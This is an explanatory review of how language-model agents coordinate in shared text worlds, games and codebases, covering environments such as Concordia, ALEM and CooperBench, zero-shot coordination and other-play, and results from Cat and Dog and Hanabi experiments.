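# Coordination among language-model agents in text environments, and how to evaluate it

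## What is a multi-agent text environment, and what counts as coordination?

A multi-agent text environment is a simulated world or a working software system in which two or more AI agents read about their surroundings as text and respond with text that a program turns into actions. It may be a survival game, a small town, a code repository or a set of office calendars. Some researchers build these environments to simulate how people behave in groups. Others want to know how well agents work alongside other agents, which matters in practice now that developers and office workers give tasks to agents in places where other people's agents are also working.

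A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, and it cannot open a file or move a character. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop, reading observations and producing actions or messages. The code that runs the loop is called the scaffold. It gathers what has happened, assembles a prompt, calls the model, extracts an action from the reply and stores what later calls will need. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) defines the agent's policy as π ≡ LLM(*f*(*o*)), where *o* is the observation and *f* is the scaffolding function that turns it into the model's input.

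A score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and experimenters usually hold one of them fixed. Entrants to the 2024 Concordia Contest, which Smith and colleagues report, submitted only scaffolds, so that a richer team could not win by paying for a stronger model. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) instead ran 13 models in the same scaffold.

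### One turn in a two-agent world

ALEM, an environment from Tessera and colleagues, is a survival game in which a team gathers materials, crafts tools and fights monsters. A simplified version with two agents, a forager and a miner, illustrates how a turn works.

The forager's observation lists its position and health, an empty inventory, the miner's location and the available actions. It also describes a nearby tree that yields nothing unless two agents act on it on the same turn. The model's context starts afresh every turn, so the scaffold adds the last eight observations and actions and the forager's private notes. The miner, three steps away, receives a different text. The forager's reply contains a message (it will chop the tree from the south side once the miner arrives), a note to itself, and exactly one action, which is to wait. The miner moves north on the same turn, without having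 seen the message. The program checks that both actions are legal, applies them together and works out the new state, in which the miner is one step closer and the tree still stands. Each agent then receives a new observation. The miner's includes the forager's message, which the miner could not act on until now.

To finish the job, both agents must stand on different sides of the tree, face it and choose the action "Do" on the same turn. If the forager acts a turn early, nothing happens. If the miner stands between the forager and the tree, the forager's action hits the miner. If either model's reply still contains no valid action after several retries, the program makes that agent do nothing, so a formatting error can look like idleness to its partner. Each step is easy on its own, but each agent's right action depends on what the other is choosing at that moment, which it cannot see.

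### Who decides what an action does

In ALEM, an agent picks from a fixed list of actions, and a program that holds all the rules computes the effect. Coded rules give the experimenter a great deal of control. For example, Tessera and colleagues can change one setting to make tasks need more agents and shorten the time allowed for handing a task over, without changing the map. However, agents can do only what the designers foresaw.

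A game master lifts that limit. The name comes from tabletop role-playing games, where one player narrates the world and rules on what the others attempt. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents Concordia, a software library that gives this role to a language model with a memory and some supporting code. An agent may write any intention in plain English, such as "Alex makes breakfast". The game master compares the attempt with its record of the world and generates an event statement, a sentence describing what happened. It then updates the "grounded variables", quantities such as money or votes that the experimenter wants tracked, and sends an observation to each agent that could have noticed the event. It can also rule an action invalid, such as a payment by an agent with no money.

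When two agents attempt conflicting actions, the game master decides what happens. In a coded world, the same two badly timed actions fail every time. In a world run by a language model, whether they fail depends on what the model generates, and a lenient game master could let a botched plan succeed. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) argues more broadly that an environment involving language models cannot be fully deterministic, which leaves little control over procedures that should end in a particular state. Designers can reduce this problem by handling parts of the environment in code. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) describes a later version of Concordia in which the game master is built from interchangeable components, some of them ordinary Python code and some of them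 model calls, so code can track money exactly while a model freely narrates everything else.

Tool environments replace the invented world with the kind of software people use at work. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents are each assigned one feature to add to the same open-source project. They have file and terminal tools and can message each other, but they work in separate copies of the code. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of five assistants a private calendar. The assistants exchange messages and then commit their changes independently, and code checks that every participant entered the meeting in the same slot. In *Worse Together* (2026), agents working for 4 to 16 researchers submit and cancel jobs against a shared overnight budget that is too small to cover them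 all. Results in these environments can be scored as exactly as in a coded game, and the tasks resemble ordinary work.

Environments also differ in timing. Concordia can run all agents at once, in turns, or with no common clock. CooperBench has no turns, so a message about an action may arrive after the recipient has already taken it. La Malfa and colleagues surveyed work from 2022 to 2025 and found only 22 papers that explicitly modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously.

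### Coordination as managing dependencies

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Activities that don't depend on each other therefore need no coordination. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover actors whose interests conflict, and it treats both cooperation and competition as ways of managing dependencies. Khatua and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an agent's capability to act and communicate in accordance with others, which is the skill needed to manage dependencies.

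Malone and Crowston sorted dependencies by type and matched each type with ways to manage it, and their list fits text environments well. The overnight budget is a shared resource, which people manage by queueing, priorities, fixed allotments or bidding. The tree that needs two agents at once imposes a simultaneity constraint, which people manage by scheduling. When one agent's output is another's input, the two agents need a common standard and notice of when the output is ready.

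Agents working on shared code can easily miss a dependency between their tasks. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study two agents that serve separate developers. Each agent sees only its own developer's request. If one agent updates a version number and the other sets a cache limit, the requests do not interact. But if one writes a lookup function that returns a list and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, the edits merge without an error and the program breaks. Mediratta and colleagues call such requests complementary, since each is useful alone but both must agree on an interface. Contradictory requests require conflicting changes to the same piece of code, as when two features need the same argument position in a function. Giving each feature its own parameter would satisfy both requests,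 but neither agent will find that solution by doing its own task well.

Mediratta and colleagues break a coordination strategy into four parts: when each agent acts, what each can see of the others' work, how they can communicate, and what rule combines their results. Many products sold as multi-agent systems fix all four in advance, with a central program, the orchestrator, splitting one task and assigning the pieces to agents. La Malfa and colleagues argue that such systems often lack real social interaction because the workflow determines how the agents work together. An orchestrator can't coordinate agents this way when separate developers make separate requests, unless someone first collects every request in one place. Mediratta and colleagues consider that impractical for a project with thousands of contributors.

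### What the incentives ask of an agent

Dependencies describe how actions fit together, but not whether the agents want them to. Game theory represents the agents' preferences in a payoff table. In the tables below, agent A picks a row and agent B picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are illustrative.

In a pure coordination game the agents want the same thing and need only match:

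| | B: Monday | B: Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Monday** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: Tuesday** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither day is better, so the agent has to predict which one its partner will pick. If the two can talk, one clear message that both follow is enough, and neither agent has any reason to lie.

A stag hunt, also called an assurance game, adds risk. Two hunters can take a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone:

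| | B: stag | B: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents prefer the stag. But an agent that hunts it alone gets nothing, so it should choose the stag only if it thinks the chance that its partner will too is above three in four (4*p* > 3). Each agent therefore has to judge its partner's reliability as well as its intentions. ALEM contains both structures. Its "hard" tasks reward only joint action, and its "soft" tasks offer a safe reward for working alone or a larger one for working together.

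In a prisoner's dilemma the interests themselves pull apart:

| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **A: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so both defect and earn 1 when they could each have earned 3 by cooperating. Predicting the partner correctly does not help, and either player can break a promise without penalty. Repeated meetings, a reputation to lose, or an enforced agreement can help. Researchers call settings like this one, where interests partly agree and partly conflict, mixed-motive. Language models are hard to test on this game because they have been trained on many papers about it, a problem Vezhnevets and colleagues raised in 2023. A careful experimenter therefore presents the same incentives in a different story.

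Everyday tasks rarely fit a single payoff table. In CalBench, for example, the assistants share the goal of scheduling a meeting, but each possible slot may require a different person to move an errand.

### What each agent can see

Agents in text environments usually have less information than the agents in the tables, who all know the payoffs. Under partial observability, each agent sees only part of the state of the world, often a different part from its partner. A CalBench assistant sees its own calendar, including the cost of moving each entry and the private reason for it, but knows only what the other assistants disclose about theirs. Even agents with identical interests can fail to coordinate if one of them hasn't shared a fact that the decision depends on.

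The standard formal model is the partially observable stochastic game. Tessera and colleagues write it as

⟨*I*, *S*, *A*, *O*, Ω, *T*, *R*⟩

Here *I* is the set of agents and *S* is the set of possible states. *A* contains the joint actions, with one action per agent, and *O* contains the joint observations. The function Ω gives each agent its own view of the current state. *T* takes a state and a joint action and returns the probabilities of the next state, and *R* gives each agent its own reward. In ALEM, sending a message is part of an agent's action, and receiving one is part of its observation. A payoff table is the simplest case, with one state and one turn.

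### From LIGHT to Concordia

Text worlds with several characters predate today's agents. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced LIGHT, a fantasy world for which crowdworkers wrote 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters. Pairs of people then played 10,777 episodes in it. On each turn a player could say one thing and take one action, and code determined the effects of physical actions such as "get", "give" or "steal". In one episode, a king gives a servant his sceptre to polish. Urbanek and colleagues trained models to predict the players' next line, gesture or action. They scored the models on how closely they resembled human play, so a model's score did not depend on whether the characters finished a task such as polishing the sceptre.

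*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a town of 25 agents that ran by themselves on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its main novelty was the scaffold, which records each agent's observations in a memory stream, a dated list in plain English. When an agent needs to act, the scaffold scores each memory for recency (which decays with every game hour), importance (rated from 1 to 10 by the language model) and relevance to the present situation. It scales the three scores to the same range, adds them, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. Two or three times a game day, once enough important events have accumulated, the model draws general conclusions from recent memories, and these reflections are added to the stream. The model also drafts a plan for the day in five to eight parts and breaks it down into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the agent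 observes its surroundings and either continues with the plan or reacts and replans. Code moves the characters around the town, while a language model decides how an object changes when an agent uses it.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days the news spread from agent to agent, and five of the twelve that had heard about it came to the right place at the right time. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. This is coordination in Malone and Crowston's sense, since the guests had to be in the same place at the same time. It is weak evidence of skill, because there was only one party in one run and no standard for how many of the twelve should have come. Human raters judged how believable the agents' interview answers were, not how well the agents coordinated.

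Later the same year, Concordia adopted the memory design and replaced the single town with a reusable library for building simulations. Users assemble each agent from components that might track its plans, hunger or finances, and they configure a game master to suit the experiment. By 2025, Vezhnevets and colleagues were distinguishing three kinds of user: evaluationists, who want a fair contest between AI systems; dramatists, who want a good story; and simulationists, who want a faithful model of society. One library can serve all three, but a game master tuned to keep a story interesting would be poorly suited to running a fair contest.

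### Two difficulties for evaluation

Any measure of coordination in these worlds has to account for the partners' behaviour, because it is part of the task. In the formal model, the next state depends on the joint action, so the outcome of an agent's choice depends on what the others choose. Going for the stag, for example, is right only if the partner will do the same. Smith and colleagues therefore split every test into the rules of the world and the background population, which is the fixed set of partners that share the world with the agent under test. Changing the population changes the test, even if the world and the agent stay the same.

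The other difficulty is that much social behaviour has no single right answer. Khatua and colleagues concede that cooperation "is hard to evaluate" and instead check its product, merged code, which either passes its tests or does not. A party has no equivalent test. Rajiv, a painter, missed Isabella's party and explained that he was busy with an upcoming show. Counting guests would score his absence as a failure of coordination, though a sensible person might well have given the same reason.

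## Can agents coordinate with an unfamiliar partner without talking first?

An agent that meets another developer's agent for the first time may have to act before it can learn anything about its partner. In this problem, which researchers call zero-shot coordination, the two agents must act well together without joint training, prior agreement about the task or a chance to discuss it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from several firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day.

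Self-play tests an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play tests it with independently made partners. A high self-play score says little about strangers, because copies share the same habits. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* as

J(*i*, *j*) = ½ E[ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²) ]

Here πᵢ¹ is agent *i*'s policy, its rule for choosing actions, when it plays role 1. Each J on the right is the expected total reward of one pairing, and E averages over the policies the two agents might produce. The formula covers both role assignments because an agent can be a good partner in one role and a bad one in the other. If a pair earns 5 when agent *i* plays role 1 and loses 10 when agent *j* does, its cross-play score is −2.5.

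### Arbitrary conventions and the other-play rule

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) defines a convention, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Driving on the left is a convention. Driving on the right would work equally well, so nobody can deduce the local rule from the road. Agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves also settle on conventions, which may differ between training runs. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes these conventions as arbitrary and workable only among agents trained together.

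Hu and colleagues use a lever game to show how strangers can coordinate without talking. Two players each choose one of ten levers, and each earns 1 point if they choose the same one. If nothing distinguishes the levers, strangers match one time in ten, so their expected score is 0.1. If one lever is instead worth only 0.9 points, agents trained together would never use it, because they can agree on a 1-point lever. Strangers who try for a 1-point lever must choose among nine identical ones, so their expected score is only about 0.11. They can earn 0.9 by both choosing the 0.9 lever, which each can single out because its value is unique.

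Other-play is a training rule that finds such solutions automatically. It chooses

π\* = arg max E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a symmetry of the game, meaning a relabelling that changes no outcome, drawn at random from all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. A plan to pull the third lever then meets a partner whose plan could have landed on any of the nine, and it earns 1/9 on average. A plan to pull the 0.9 lever survives every shuffle. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent whose partner uses other-play can do no better than to use it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and restates the task as finding the best single algorithm to recommend to every player of a random game without shared labels.

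### Names can replace an agreement

If one lever in the lever game is painted red, both strangers might pick it for that reason alone. The red lever is then a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without talking. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded shared labels of this kind from the other-play setting. In a text environment everything has a name, so language-model agents have labels they could use to coordinate.

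Language-model agents can often coordinate without talking when the task is to give matching answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models open-ended prompts, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving the same answer as another agent. Copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies but more often than people. The copies' similarity hurt them when the reward was for giving different answers, because they still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

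But models and people do not always find the same things salient. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) reused multiple-choice questions that earlier experimenters had asked about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where some of the best answers depended on culture. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option closed the gap, but more reasoning did not. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long rationale and then chose the first option listed, even though the experimenters had shuffled the options.

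### The Cat and Dog game

Matching an answer is easier than agreeing on what a signal means. Hayler and colleagues study the harder task with Cat and Dog, a game from earlier work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a wall hides it from Bob. She has four options:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, for free
- leave the light off, for free
- remove the wall, which costs the pair 5 points and lets Bob see the animal
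- bail, which ends the game with 1 point

Bob then either guesses the animal, which scores +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails, which scores 0.5. The two players share every gain and loss.

If both know that a lit lamp means "cat", they earn 10 every time. The opposite code works equally well, and nothing in the rules favours either. Removing the wall needs no code and earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible Bob. Suppose Alice signals instead, Bob always guesses, and he shares her code with probability *p*. The pair then expects

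10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This exceeds 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. With no reason to favour either code, *p* is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average, so a careful Alice removes the wall. Once Alice has signalled, Bob should guess if *p* is above 0.525, because guessing then earns more on average than the 0.5 he gets for bailing. A slight preference for one code is therefore enough reason for Bob to guess, but not for Alice to rely on him.

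### What language-model agents did

Hayler and colleagues tested text agents and code agents. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the events so far, and replies with one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program for both roles, Alice and Bob, so the experimenters can pair one agent's Alice with another agent's Bob. In the prompts, they explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it.

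Text agents that played Cat and Dog with other models scored well below the 5 points available for removing the wall. Gemini 3 Pro always used a lit lamp to mean "cat", so it did well with itself and badly with others. In one failed game, playing Alice, it wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but still paired action with the first-named option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that a light is an active warning and so naturally means "dog". Its reasoning did not consider bailing.

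To see each model's habits more clearly, Hayler and colleagues prompted it 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw. Bob learns nothing from a light that is always on, so if he guesses, he is right half the time and the pair averages zero. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, followed the safe policy in both roles, removing the wall as Alice and bailing as Bob when they saw only a signal. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, did far worse than Qwen3-14B.

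Extra reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort, and Hayler and colleagues found that the model was more likely to invent a shared convention when it reasoned longer. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its averages of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort each have a standard error of about one point, too large to establish a trend. More reasoning had the opposite effect on newer models. From low to high effort, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time, and Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. In a small test with five games per pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 points in every game it played as Alice, which is possible only if it always removed the wall, whereas its predecessor had always signalled.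 Neither model size nor release date reliably predicts the results.

### Changing the words but not the game

Hayler and colleagues then changed the description of Cat and Dog without changing the payoffs. When "light on" and "light off" became "red light" and "blue light", the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. When the whole description was in German, Qwen3-14B bailed more often as Alice. An agent that reasoned only from the payoffs would have behaved the same way under every description. A correct answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the problem.

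Translation can also reverse a code. Many code agents paired signals with animals in alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. Even in English, the agents disagreed about the order of the signals, which determines whether a lit lamp means "cat" or "dog". Sorting by spelling puts "off" before "on", but some agents ranked "on" first, and others treated off and on as 0 and 1.

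Another variant told each model that its partner was an identical copy of itself. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could then use it safely and earn 10. Instead, performance fell. GPT-5.2 cut its rate of removing the wall from about 75% to about 5% and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The rates for Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think fell from over 95% to around 50% when the animal was a dog, and as Bob they guessed more often. The models acted as if they shared a consistent code with their copies, but they did not.

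Other experiments with identical copies look more encouraging. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models single-round games with payoff tables and told them that their counterparts ran the same model. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games, and Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. The open-weight models' gains came mostly in games that reward players for making the same choice. In games that reward different choices, several of these models, including Gemma 3 12B, came close to the worst possible result.

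In every trial of that study, the models were told that their partner was identical, so we can't tell from the scores whether the information helped. Ballestero and colleagues varied this information and found that telling models they faced a copy changed their written reasoning considerably but had little effect on outcomes on average. Being alike is enough when both agents must do the same thing. But in Cat and Dog, Alice must send a different signal for each animal and Bob must read it correctly, so they need a code that stays the same from one call to the next.

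### Nine small environments

Cat and Dog is one of nine environments in which Hayler and colleagues tested both kinds of agent. Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats a disguised version of it for ten rounds, so the players can develop a code as they play. In a harder version, Alice isn't told which signal each of her buttons sends. In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds a card, and the first player's move can reveal which card they hold. The original version has one best plan, while the "fixed" version has two equally good ones and a safe alternative. In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. In Narrow Tunnel, they must swap ends through a gap that only one can fit through at a time. In Matrix Game, both players must find the same good cell in a large payoff table. In Permuted Levers, each player has a private numbering of five equal levers.

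The failure rates below come from text agents playing with copies of themselves. The scores come from code agents and are averaged over Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Here, self-play means that one program plays both roles, and cross-play means that programs written by different models play together. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Environment | Grok 4.1 Fast failures | GPT-5.2 failures | Code agents, self-play | Code agents, cross-play |
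|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 9% | 9.75 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 16% | 96.33 | 25.49 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, hidden signals | 8% | 14% | 73.40 | 51.21 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 10% | 9.48 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, fixed | 21% | 20% | 9.87 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 10% | −184.61 | −146.85 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 2% | −11.47 | −21.83 |
| Matrix Game | 34% | 22% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
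| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 4.58 | 5.49 |

Hayler and colleagues conclude that both text agents had high failure rates in seven of the nine tasks, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. They apply a strict standard, arguing that failure rates should be near zero in games this simple, so Grok's 4% in Ad-Hoc Conventions counts as high even though it averaged 95.8 points out of 100. The count of seven tasks comes from self-play. Cost limited cross-play between text agents mainly to Cat and Dog, a card-hinting game and a small version of Hanabi.

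The code agents provide the broader test with unfamiliar partners, and most of their scores fell when they played with another model's program. In Narrow Tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5's program had the player heading right yield, while GPT-5.2's had that player go first. Each rule works when both players follow it, but when the two programs play together, both players wait or both try to enter the gap, depending on their roles. Two programs by the same model could also fail to coordinate. In Cat and Dog, Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 when each played both roles and −7.50 when paired with one another, although the second average comes from only three pairs.

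Two versions of Tiny Hanabi show when names help partners coordinate. In the fixed version, nearly all the programs matched the first letter to the first card, and cross-play scores almost equalled self-play scores. An other-play agent ignores names, so it would have taken the safe option and scored fewer points. In the original version, the single best plan conflicts with alphabetical order. Some programs followed the payoffs and others the alphabet, so cross-play scores fell. In a separate game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff.

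In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a card in the other player's hand, and similar cards make natural hints. Text agents from different models matched human players, who succeed about 75% of the time. Code agents did poorly because they wrote elaborate sorting schemes that no partner was likely to share.

### Hanabi

The standard larger test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a shared token to tell a partner which of its cards have a given colour or number. Three misplayed cards end the game. Hints are scarce, so good players infer more from them than they literally state.

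Hu and colleagues trained specialised agents on the two-player game. Agents trained with a standard method averaged 23.97 in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with partners from separate training runs. One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second". Adding other-play, which shuffled the colours separately for each player during training, raised the cross-play average to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, they averaged 17.65 in cross-play without other-play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75, than with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

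Language models can play Hanabi without training runs because they have read about it. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in teams of two to five. The best, including o3, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. These scores depended heavily on the scaffold. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7 points when they had to track what each player knew instead of receiving those deductions from the game software. DeepSeek R1 scored 14.2 in two-player games with a simple prompt, while an earlier benchmark had reported 6.

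In a small cross-play test, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. The mixed teams scored between o4-mini's average of 11.3 and Grok 3 Mini's 14.9, and their scores did not collapse as they did in Hu and colleagues' work. The result seems encouraging for language models, but the test covered only one pair of models, and every player used the same scaffold. The scoring was also lenient, because a team kept its points after losing its last life.

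Hayler and colleagues used a harsher version with three colours, three numbers and a single life, in which one misplayed card reduces the score to zero. Text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that a specialised method reaches. Most failures came from conventions that only one partner was following. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a newly drawn red 1 that GPT-5.2 could safely play. The hint also applied to an older card, a duplicate of a yellow 1 already on the table. GPT-5.2 followed the common human convention that hinted cards are worth playing, and played the older card first. The pair lost its only life and scored zero. With three lives and lenient scoring, the same misunderstanding would have lowered the pair's score much less.

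### Agreeing on principles in advance

Other-play begins with a question from Hu and colleagues about designers who cannot coordinate on any particular game: "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" Hayler and colleagues offer a version for language models, the coordination-friendly definition, which is a short set of general principles that every developer adds to its agent's prompt. Their hand-written definition tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To detect such a convention, the agent asks whether a different but equivalent code could replace the one it is using, and whether two identical players could swap the roles it has assigned.

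In Cat and Dog, the definition worked almost perfectly for text agents. Every pairing of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned exactly 5 in every game. Showing the same models examples of good coordination in other games helped much less. In self-play across the nine environments, the definition lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate in six and GPT-5.2's in five.

Playing safe also lowered some scores. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, where ten rounds leave time to establish a code, Grok's average fell from 95.8 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50, because both revealed the answer every round. In Brittle Bridge, the definition stopped Grok's agents from collapsing the bridge but left more of them stuck, each waiting for the other to go first. Code agents in cross-play improved from −0.51 to 4.46 in Cat and Dog, but dropped from 9.53 to 7.10 in the fixed version of Tiny Hanabi, because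 the programs had already shared an alphabetical code and the definition steered them away from it. The definition did not improve text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi.

Hayler and colleagues also searched for a better definition automatically. A model proposed changes to the wording, and the search kept those that improved cross-play between Grok 4.1 Fast's programs in Cat and Dog and in Brittle Bridge. The resulting sentence tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by a partner. It worked better than the hand-written definition for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent in self-play. It also brought modest gains when programs by different models were paired, but none when the paired programs were written separately by the same model.

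A shared definition is itself a convention, so independent developers must first agree on one. Hayler and colleagues assume that they can. That is more reasonable than expecting a separate agreement for each task, since one definition could cover many games. However, the experiments gave the definition to both partners or to neither, so they do not show what happens when only one developer adopts it. In Cat and Dog, adoption by one side would still help, because an Alice who removes the wall earns 5 with any competent Bob, and a Bob who bails at an unexplained signal at least avoids the −10. But in games where the players must take different roles to succeed, a cautious agent could leave its partner waiting.

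### Why the agents fail

Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures partly to weak theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. They caution that failure in Cat and Dog does not show whether an agent misjudged how its partner would read a signal or never noticed that they lacked a shared convention. They think both contribute to the failures.

The traces contain signs of each. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning noted that the code was arbitrary, but the model used it anyway, so the problem in that game was how it predicted Bob's choice or weighed the risk. GPT-5.2's reasoning treated its own code as the natural one and never mentioned an alternative. The agents were also strongly averse to giving up 5 points to remove the wall, which could lead even an agent that fully understood its partner to make the same choice. However, written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what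 drives a model's choice. For open-weight models, Hayler and colleagues found that the hidden reasoning closely matched the explanation given with each action, but both could leave out the real cause.

The definition's success in Cat and Dog does not show that agents reason about their partners. It tells agents to check for arbitrary codes and avoid them, which they can do without thinking about the partner. Varying the number of points deducted for removing the wall would be more informative. If removal deducts *c* points, signalling has the higher expected score only when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*/20, which is 0.95 for a 1-point deduction and 0.55 for a 9-point deduction. An experimenter could ask Alice to estimate *p* and then check whether her choice changes at the deduction her estimate implies. If Alice reports a *p* near 1, she has missed the ambiguity or misjudged Bob. If she reports 0.5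 and still signals when removal deducts 5 points, she has understood the ambiguity but chosen badly.

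## Can agents that talk to each other carry out a shared task?

In Cat and Dog, one message about what the light means would be enough, but most shared tasks require agents to agree on more than one fact. The agents have to divide the work, tell each other what they decide, keep to those decisions, and notice when a partner's plan affects their own. Researchers have studied such tasks mainly in shared code and in games, with agents that have the same goal and can message each other freely.

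### The solo baseline

When a team of agents fails, the task may have been too hard for the model. To test this, experimenters run a solo baseline, in which one agent does all the work, and compare its score with the team's. If one agent can usually add two features to a program and two agents usually can't, the difficulty of the programming does not explain the failure.

A comparison between a single agent and a pair must give both the same total workload. Suppose an agent builds any one feature correctly 80% of the time. If two such agents each built one feature without interfering with each other, both would succeed only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), assuming their errors are independent. Comparing that 64% with the 80% for one feature would make even perfect coordination look like a failure.

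The solo agent still has an advantage over the team because it sees both requests, knows its own plans and never has to merge its work with another agent's. Even a skilled team might do worse when it splits the work, and experimenters can estimate how much worse by giving people the same split task. They can also count only the tasks in which each agent has shown it can do its own part. Khatua and colleagues did both with CooperBench.

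### Two features, one codebase

CooperBench contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to separate copies of the same code. For each set of features, Khatua and colleagues wrote a version of the code that includes them all and passes all the tests, so the two features in a task are always compatible. But in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so an agent that ignores its partner is likely to write code that conflicts with its partner's. A small model resolves trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that pairs don't fail because of formatting.

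Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the solo rate. MiniMax-M2's success rate fell by a similar proportion. The rates for two smaller Qwen models fell less, but their solo rates were already low. The gap between solo agents and pairs was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination only when the programming is easy. The gap was narrow on the hardest tasks simply because a pair cannot do worse than a solo agent that fails.

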